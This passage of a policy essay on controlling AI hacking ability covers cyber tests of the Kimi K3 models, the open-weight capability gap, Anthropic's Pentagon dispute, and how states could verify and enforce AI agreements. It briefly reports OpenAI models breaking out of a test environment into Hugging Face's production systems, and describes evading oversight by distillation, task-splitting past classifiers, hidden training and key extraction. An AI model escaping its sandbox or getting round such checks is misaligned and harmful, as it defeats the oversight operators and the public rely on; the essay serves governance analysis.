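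The advisory also accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3, because the June order had kept it offline between two periods of sale. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which is consistent with the accusation but doesn't prove it. If the agencies are right, a few weeks of hosted access were enough to help a competitor.

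A provider that discovers distillation can ban the accounts responsible, but it can't remove its model's answers from a rival's training data. If the rival then publishes its own model, attackers can download a model that has some of the original's abilities but not its safeguards.

### The tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability.

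One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' programs in Chrome. It measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome for the victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

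| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Leading US closed models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws where the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Most of these figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The closed models' ExploitBench average comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and GLM-5.2's code execution result comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

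Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of Kimi K3's success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

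The institutes called their results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they ran only some of their tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards. This makes the comparison a fair measure of ability, but it understates how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker relative to the closed models, because an attacker would normally face those safeguards on a closed model and almost none on Kimi K3.

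The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weak results, which is plausible because a developer can't learn much about hacking from a hosted model that refuses to discuss it. But the weakness didn't last. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures.

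*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one small company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two for Mythos 5. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. These differences are too small to show that either model is better. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused nothing. The test networks had no active defenders, so AISI warns that success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

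### How long a limit on closed models can hold

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models could do what the best closed models had done four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models from February on short tasks but only a model from the previous November on simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests. In December, AISI found that the gap was broadly unchanged.

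The US government restricted Mythos 5 in June, and by late November anyone with enough chips could download and run a rough equivalent. Even a perfectly enforced order would therefore have delayed access to that level of hacking ability by only about five months. The license proposed earlier for supplying models like Mythos 5 would also have to change as downloadable models improve. Otherwise, officials would soon be vetting customers for models whose equivalents attackers could download.

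A limit of this length is still useful if defenders use the time, as the members of Project Glasswing did. But a utility may have to wait more than five months for a planned shutdown before it can update a control system. Two newer closed models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed AISI's hardest simulated network, where Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both failed. If the gap stays the same, a downloadable model should be able to complete it by about the middle of 2027. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

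The gap could widen if Chinese developers lost access to chips or stopped publishing their best models, but it could also shrink further. The gap is a poor basis for a permanent prohibition, but a reasonable one for deciding how quickly grid operators need to prepare.

### Limits at the moment of release

The case for publishing weights is strong for most models. A hospital or utility can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to a provider, adapt it to a specialised task, and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study the weights directly, as some of AISI's safety researchers do. Competition also lowers prices, which benefits honest security teams as much as attackers. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models solved every time.

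Defenders sometimes need open-weight models urgently. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack. A hosted model's filters may misclassify a defender's work as an attack, or the provider may have switched the model off.

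Many governments have worried about the second possibility since the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one protection against another state's decisions, but call this protection "more politically exposed" than people commonly assume. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, whose government could stop the next release. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a utility has already downloaded, but within a year that copy may be well behind the models that attackers use.

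The main argument for limiting the publication of model weights is that it cannot be undone. A provider that discovers its hosted model is more dangerous than it thought can add a filter or withdraw the model, but a developer that has already published the weights can do neither. Waiting a few months to publish has some drawbacks for users, but they can still get the weights later.

A short, conditional delay seems justified for the few models that are far better at complete attacks than anything already available for download, though a general ban on open release would not be sensible. The developer would give public testers access before publishing the weights. If the model exceeded an agreed threshold, the developer could sell hosted access but would have to hold back the weights for a fixed period while vetted defenders used the model. The delay would end early if an equivalent model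 became available elsewhere. Moonshot followed nearly this sequence with Kimi K3, and the institutes published their results on 23 July, before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. But the institutes had no power to delay the release, and Moonshot went ahead under its own license, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

American companies would gain from a rule that held back their Chinese competitors, so China would be unlikely to accept thresholds set by the United States. Testers from both countries would have to run the same tests and publish the results. Without China, the publication delay would not cover most of the models it was meant for. Countries with no leading developer would also have reason to object, because during the delay they would depend on hosted access that a foreign government could cut off. Guaranteeing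 their grid operators vetted access for that period would meet part of this objection.

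## How states could verify each other's compliance

Export controls don't stop a state from using its own models on its own chips. If a prohibition is to bind armies, intelligence agencies and state laboratories too, other governments will want to verify that these bodies comply. A private supplier might instead try to hold its own government to a limit, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

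American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic allowed military customers some uses it denied ordinary ones, including offensive hacking, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also couldn't see directly how the military used the model. The government version of Claude scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring software couldn't block anything.

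In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers hadn't foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and within days Hegseth had applied the label under two laws.

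The two laws led to two cases, with opposite results so far. In August the California court ruled against the designation under the first law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, notes that the same court had refused in April to suspend that designation, citing "an active military conflict."

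According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court held in September, by two votes to one, that a supplier's power to shape its model's behaviour can be a supply chain risk even if the supplier means well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. In October, Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that Anthropic had requested a rehearing by the full court. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request.

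The case will not settle whether the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous killing, whoever wins. The California court stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other companies raised no such concerns. A company's terms therefore bind a government only until a competitor offers looser ones. The government's position in the case is also a bad sign for verification, because officials who consider an American supplier's influence over its own model a security risk are unlikely to be more relaxed about a foreign inspector.

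### Declarations and undeclared sites

Verification would normally start with each state declaring its large computing clusters and what they do, and the other parties would check that declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this checking into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that the declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A state that wants to cheat will look for the task its rivals do worst, so doing three of them well is of little use if the fourth is done badly.

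Inspectors who check only what a state declares can miss a secret programme, as happened in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material. During the 1980s Iraq was also secretly developing equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting. Their job was to account for declared material, so they were not looking for it. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers and a defector and foreign intelligence services helped them decide where to look.

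In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to fix this weakness. States that accept it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as building enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces to test for uranium particles. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but joining is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline.

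An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the original mistake. Inspectors would also lack a good substitute for the swabs. Enrichment leaves particles that are very hard to clean up, but an operator can wipe a chip's memory, and nobody who examines the chip a month later will be able to tell which model it ran.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for hidden data centres. A hidden data centre may look like any other warehouse, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, but only a few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors would compare the number of chips a country received with the number in its declared data centres, then install cameras to check that the chips stay there.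 Inspections could start as soon as governments allowed them.

Suppose that factory and customs records show deliveries of one million H100s to a country. Inspectors find 970,000 of them, and the government can prove that it scrapped another 10,000, which leaves 20,000 unaccounted for. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights, in about five months. A discrepancy of 2 percent would be enough to hide the training of a large model. The count also depends on the accuracy of the delivery records, which smuggling makes less reliable. Records from a country's own chip factories would need separate checks.

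Inspectors will sometimes want to see a site that nobody declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong procedure for this, called a challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected member has no right to refuse, although it may cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The treaty's Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

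By 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had publicly requested a challenge inspection, although members had accused one another of serious violations. The likely reasons would also apply to AI. A government that demands an inspection reveals what it suspects and perhaps how it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it, and it may demand an inspection in return. States might still want this power as a deterrent, but an AI agreement should rely mainly on routine visits to randomly chosen sites, which require no accusation.

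### Checking what the chips computed

The same chips can train a forbidden model as easily as a permitted one. Proposals for telling the two apart mostly rely on accounting for chip-hours. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator logs every job and saves intermediate results. Inspectors pick some jobs at random, rerun parts of them, and compare the results with the saved ones. Once they are satisfied with the log, they subtract the declared work from the total to find how many chip-hours are unaccounted for.

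If the log accounts for 7 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours, 200,000 remain. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent of maximum speed, so the remainder is less than a third of one percent of what such a run would need. The inspectors can be confident that no such training took place there that month. But Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, fits on 18 H100s when compressed, so someone could use the same 200,000 chip-hours to run 15 copies of it for the whole month. Verification weakens as the forbidden activity needs less computing power, basically because any accounting has some error and a small enough activity falls within it.

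Running a job again means handing over the developer's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a two-part solution. States would install simple, single-purpose devices in each other's data centres to record evidence of what the chips did. They would also build a data centre that both sides had examined thoroughly enough to trust, and re-run jobs there. Little more than the verdict would leave the facility. Nobody has built such a facility for AI, and two intelligence services would have to agree that neither had tampered with it.

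Some methods don't require anyone to hand over code. Scher and Thiergart think highly of one that limits the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to anything outside the group. The slow link would be fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for the large updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. This should need only minor changes to existing equipment. It would help enforce a limit on training, but not a ban on using AI to attack power grids, because an attacker needs little more than text answers.

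A newer approach is to measure the electricity that a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. His software learned the pattern of permitted work, which was answering requests and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds. It also detected training disguised in other ways, although it had been given no examples of disguises. Detectors that learn from examples of training can do much worse against unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson cites a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which detection of one such disguise fell to 43 percent.

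The prototype is far from ready to verify a treaty. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. The test model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. More seriously, the software has to learn from recordings made on the suspect's own chips. When Kimpson slipped about 90 seconds of training into half an hour of recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the system no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all and raised no other alarms. Inspectors would need complete control of the chip while they made the recordings. Even then, the method shows only whether a chip is training or answering requests. It probably can't distinguish permitted requests from prohibited ones, because the current would look much the same.

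To tell those two apart, a person or a program has to read the text. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes running classifiers over every request, answer and tool use to detect forbidden research. It acknowledges that users can disguise their work to fool the classifier, as they do with commercial providers. But a provider usually wants to catch such users, whereas a state that is breaking an agreement would be helping them.

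Chips could also keep some of the records themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's internal software. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop trustworthy counters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. He concludes that the methods treaties need most are also the least developed. He sensibly argues that the hardware needn't be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is the principle behind the IAEA's seals.

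### Employees and intelligence services

People who work on a forbidden project may report it through whistleblower programmes or in interviews, neither of which needs new technology. Baker and colleagues count these as two of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are national intelligence, security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors such as Kimpson's. Ideally, each layer could expose a violation by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to avoid detection.

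Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 people reports it is about 95 percent. With five people, it is about 5 percent. The real figures depend on how frightened or loyal the staff are. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An AI agreement would need to give whistleblowers a confidential way to reach the inspectors, and probably a promise of asylum.

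Inspectors interview employees separately and look for accounts that don't match. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it. An interview also proves little if the employee's government has coached them.

Intelligence services can work without the other side's permission. Satellites can detect new power lines and the heat from a large data centre, and an intercepted message or a human source might reveal what the chips are for. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to show the broad outline of a country's computing but not the details of particular computations. Intelligence is also hard to use in a dispute, because the accuser usually won't publish its sources. Intelligence can also be wrong. In early 2003 the United States insisted that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It had not, and IAEA inspectors who had returned to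 the country reported no evidence of a revival.

The methods vary a good deal in how soon states could use them.

| Method | What it mainly shows | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, visits and cameras | Whether declared chips are in place | Usable now, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Cloud companies' billing records | How much computing each customer bought | In everyday use, but only within each company |
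| Power meters for whole buildings | Whether a site runs many chips | In everyday use |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Violations that many people know about | Usable now, with precedents in other fields |
| Attestation by AI chips | Which software a chip is running | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Prototype on a single chip |
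| Slow links between groups of chips | That the group can't easily join a large training run | Proposed, with mostly existing technology |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Whether declared jobs were real | Proposed |
| Tamper-evident counters inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Proposed, with no working prototype |

### Showing that a safeguard ran

A state may want to prove that its companies screen requests for attacks, but not want foreigners to read the requests. Attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and which software it is running, might make this possible. It depends on hardware features that Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced, usually called Confidential Computing.

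Suppose several states require every provider of a strong hacking model to pass requests through an approved classifier. Their experts examine the complete program, which sends each request to the classifier and forwards only the permitted ones to the model. They then compute the program's fingerprint, a short string that changes if even one character of the code changes. When a chip starts up, its hardware allows only approved system software to load and computes the fingerprint of the program it is about to run. The hardware signs this fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The inspecting state then compares the signed fingerprint with the approved one.

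Users' requests arrive encrypted, and only the approved program can decrypt them. At the end of each day, the program could sign a short summary, for example that it screened 50 million requests with version 12 of the classifier and blocked 4,000. The inspectors would receive only these numbers. They could also send test requests into the protected area, keeping them secret so the provider couldn't prepare for them. They would get back only a pass or a fail, so they couldn't extract the model's weights. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined.

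The signature proves that the classifier ran, but not that it was effective. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign divided their work into small tasks that looked harmless, and an attested classifier could miss such tasks as easily as an ordinary one. The signature also doesn't show who the user was, whether a grid operator had authorized a test, or what the user did with the answers.

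A second copy of the model, running on other chips without the classifier, would be a bigger gap. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips with the approved program can load them, but this doesn't help if somebody already has an unencrypted copy, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Inspectors could also compare the signed totals with the traffic entering the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world as evidence of how it uses its chips. If the connection carried far more requests than the attested programs had screened, the provider would have to explain the difference. Neither record would include a request that somebody typed inside the data centre.

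All of this assumes the key is still secret. A state that extracts the key from a chip can sign whatever it likes, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. States would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since Beijing would have to believe signatures from American chips and Washington would have to believe signatures from Huawei's.

### A limit on the size of training

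A ban on training models with more than 10²⁶ operations would be easy to verify by AI standards, because breaking it takes about 30,000 H100s for 100 days, a lot of electricity, and enough engineers that one might disclose it. Even so, Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, though they probably could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small sites, which makes their judgement more convincing.

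The accounting would have to be very precise in a country with many chips. If a state has a million H100s and inspectors can't account for 1 percent of the chips' time, the state can hide the equivalent of 10,000 chips and reach the limit in a little under ten months. To extend this to at least five years, inspectors would have to reduce the unaccounted share to about 0.16 percent.

The rule would also become less effective over time. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a state could obey the limit and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent. Lowering the limit would compensate for this, but it would make violations smaller and harder to find. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a given ability forever, and see its role as giving defenders time to prepare for the newest models.

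### A rule for hosted hacking services

Under this rule, nobody may offer a hosted model that is very good at breaking into computers unless it runs behind agreed safeguards. Foreign officials could check a public service simply by opening accounts under false names and asking for help with an attack. A provider might recognise the testers and apply the safeguards only to them, but this gets harder as the test accounts become more varied and look more like those of ordinary customers. Attestation could add evidence that the same safeguards apply to everyone. The rule looks fairly verifiable for commercial services within a few years, especially since providers who want foreign customers have a reason to cooperate.

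The rule would not cover a state's own hacking unit, which offers no service to anyone. Extending it to such units would require states to find 18 chips among perhaps a million. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months. They think sensors would miss small operations because the margins of error are too large, and staff reports would miss them because so few people need to know. Security features inside the chips and taps on the data passing between them might still work, but only if every capable chip in the country had them, including the intelligence services' chips.

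Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse work that would violate international agreements. This training could stop a junior officer acting on his own, but probably not a government that has the model's weights.

### A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions

In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would be harder to verify than either of the other rules. Software that broke this commitment could run on a single server in one of a country's most secret buildings, on chips the country bought long before any agreement, and only a handful of officers might know about it. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort.

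A state can keep a partly automatic military system out of public view for years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. The public learned of Perimeter only in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Even an inspector with full access might not be able to tell whether a state had complied. Suppose a model combines radar and satellite data, concludes that missiles are on their way, and recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide follows the recommendation. A human made the decision, but he may have had no realistic way to check the model's conclusion. Whether the state complied depends on how much time and independent information he had, which examining the software wouldn't reveal.

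States could still describe their launch procedures to each other in general terms, including which steps a person must perform by hand, and invite observers to an exercise. Observers would see only the equipment in the room that day, but a government that later automated a manual step would have to actively deceive its rivals and keep the officers involved quiet. States could also agree on rules that are easier to describe, such as requiring a warning from two separate sensor systems before anyone considers a launch.

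The best reason to expect compliance is that leaders have little wish to give up the decision to launch missiles. A president who let a model make that decision would hand over his most important power, and a false alarm could destroy his own country. A state may be tempted to train a larger model in secret because it would gain an advantage over rivals who obeyed the limit. The temptation to automate a launch is weaker and comes mainly from the fear that a first strike would leave nobody alive to give the order. Submarines that can survive such a strike reduce that fear and would probably do more to keep humans in charge than inspecting the software.

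## Penalties, incentives and the reaction of other states

When an inspection or audit proves a breach, the offender has to lose more than it gained, or others will copy it. Governments can fine a company, prosecute its managers or cut it off from foreign technology. They can't fine another state, so they have to withhold something it wants, such as chips, access to models or trade.

### What a company can lose

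An American AI provider that broke an export rule today would face the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act. For each violation, the Commerce Department can impose a civil fine of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported the fixed amount after it last rose, in 2025. Baker McKenzie explains that it hasn't changed since because a government shutdown interrupted the inflation statistics that increases depend on. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. According to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026), these penalties can apply even to a company with no factory, staff or exports in the United States, if it makes its goods with American technology.

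In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China, according to *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, which were worth about $126 million. The company had sent the machines through South Korea, but BIS concluded that the work done there did not make them Korean products. Applied Materials also has to pass several audits, and it could lose its export rights for three years if it breaks the settlement, Supply Chain Dive reported.

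An earlier case is closer to AI models because it involved software and technical knowledge as well as hardware. Cadence, which sells chip-design tools, had supplied Chinese organisations tied to military supercomputers. It paid the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $95 million and forfeited another $45 million under an agreement with the Justice Department, according to the bureau's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025).

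Losing access to American technology can be worse than a fine. In April 2018 BIS barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts for seven years because ZTE had lied about disciplining staff involved in illegal sales to Iran. ZTE stopped its main operations within four weeks. President Trump said President Xi had asked him to look into the matter, and BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. The ban was effective against ZTE, but Trump was willing to bargain it away once the Chinese government got involved.

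### How large a fine has to be

A company that breaks a rule for profit will compare its gain with the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. The penalty deters the company only if:

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain

If a breach yields $50 million and the authorities catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed $500 million to make breaches unprofitable on average. That total includes any profits confiscated by a court.

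American law often can't produce such a penalty. Suppose a seller makes $50 million on goods worth $126 million, the value in the Applied Materials case. The maximum civil fine is $252 million, so the sale is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about one in five (50/252). Mondaq notes that BIS settles for less than the maximum in most cases. BIS imposed its largest stand-alone penalty, $300 million, on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. BIS estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A fine of exactly twice the profit deters only sellers who expect at least an even chance of getting caught.

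Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has argued that the maximum fines are too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that pending legislation could raise them and that the government has been doing less training and outreach. Combining higher fines with less training and outreach would work poorly for a new rule on AI, since providers would have little experience of complying with it.

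For hosted access, the maximum fine depends on what counts as one violation. A customer who pays $200 a month generates so little revenue that the fixed maximum of $374,474 per violation applies. If each account is one violation, that is the most a provider can be fined for serving one attacker. If each answer is one violation, 1,336 answers would raise the maximum above $500 million. Legislators should define a violation in the law, because otherwise a provider can't know whether it is risking a minor expense or bankruptcy.

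Governments can also increase the chance of detection by treating companies that report their own breaches more leniently. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that the German company Bosch paid $36 million over exports to Huawei and avoided criminal prosecution because it had cooperated. For example, a $500 million fine with a one in ten chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $50 million. If halving the fine for companies that report themselves raised the share of breaches that come to light to three in ten, the expected penalty would be at least $75 million. This approach would suit providers, since they often discover a customer's misuse long before anyone else does.

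The calculation assumes that whoever broke the rule did so on purpose and can pay. A front company with no assets can ignore any fine, so prosecutors have to find the people behind it. A careless provider may earn only a few hundred dollars from a customer who blacks out a city. A small fine would cancel that gain, but it wouldn't give the provider a reason to spend millions on monitoring. If the blackout cost $10 billion and the authorities traced only one case in ten to the provider, the fine would have to be $100 billion to reflect the harm. Few companies could pay that, and it wouldn't bring back anyone who died in a hospital without power. For harm that money can't repair, governments need to make providers check customers and monitor use beforehand, and fine those that skip the checks even when no attack follows.

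### Why the calculation fails for states

A government that attacks a neighbour's grid may believe the attack will help it win a war, which matters more to it than any penalty other states can realistically impose. The leaders who order the attack rarely suffer from sanctions themselves, and may even gain support at home by blaming foreigners. Other governments may also disagree about who carried out the attack, especially if the evidence is secret intelligence.

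Sanctions also cost the states that impose them. If the United States stops selling chips to a country, American companies lose the revenue and a competitor may get the customer. Each state would prefer that others impose the sanctions, so a threat of joint sanctions is less credible than it appears.

Finally, penalties work only if the offender still has something to lose. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so threatening to withhold them adds little pressure. A country that gets chips and strong models because it complies has a good reason to keep complying. This is the main argument for treating access as a reward, which works best on countries that depend on imports and aren't already under sanctions.

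### The threat to countries that tolerate evasion

The November 2026 rule on remote computing applies this kind of pressure to whole countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. The department may restrict imports from their countries, require new licenses for advanced chips, or lower their status in the American export control system, which could make other controlled goods harder to buy. It may also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five that now need licenses because of diversion risk, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

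Some of the governments responded quickly. Singapore's government said it doesn't condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). A Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres and said, "We don’t want to be a hub for transshipment". Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects.

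It is too early to credit the threat with changing anyone's behaviour. Malaysia announced on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, that it was checking whether imported chips had since left the country. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided a suspected company's office at the FBI's request. Both governments were already cooperating to some extent, perhaps because they expected pressure or were embarrassed by the smuggling.

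The threat is also blunt, because import restrictions could hurt a furniture maker for something a data centre did. The Commerce Department itself judges whether a government "tolerates" evasion, and a small country may look tolerant when it simply has too few inspectors to trace the chips.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving this judgement to an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator that enforces them. Members would refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries, and refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries.

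Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. ICAO itself imposes no penalties, but governments take its standards seriously because their airlines want to fly to the United States.

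Another precedent is the grey list that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes of countries with weak controls against money laundering. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Losing an AI certificate could have a similar effect if investors thought it would leave a country's data centres without chips.

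The proposal deals with free riders by requiring each member to write the trade restrictions into its law in order to keep its own certificate. Penalties would then follow automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this makes the system fragile, since the departure of one or two large markets could lead others to leave.

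They also cite a study by Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties failed to achieve their aims but that those on trade and finance generally succeeded. This is weaker evidence that trade penalties would make a security treaty work than it seems, since a trade treaty may succeed because its members want to trade. But the study did identify enforcement mechanisms as the one design choice that could improve other kinds of treaty.

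Controlling imports would be much harder for AI than for aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a chair, and a factory in a certified country can also download such a model. Governments could more easily restrict hosted services and their own purchases. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That order applied only to one country's companies, whereas under certification any country could regain access by meeting the standard.

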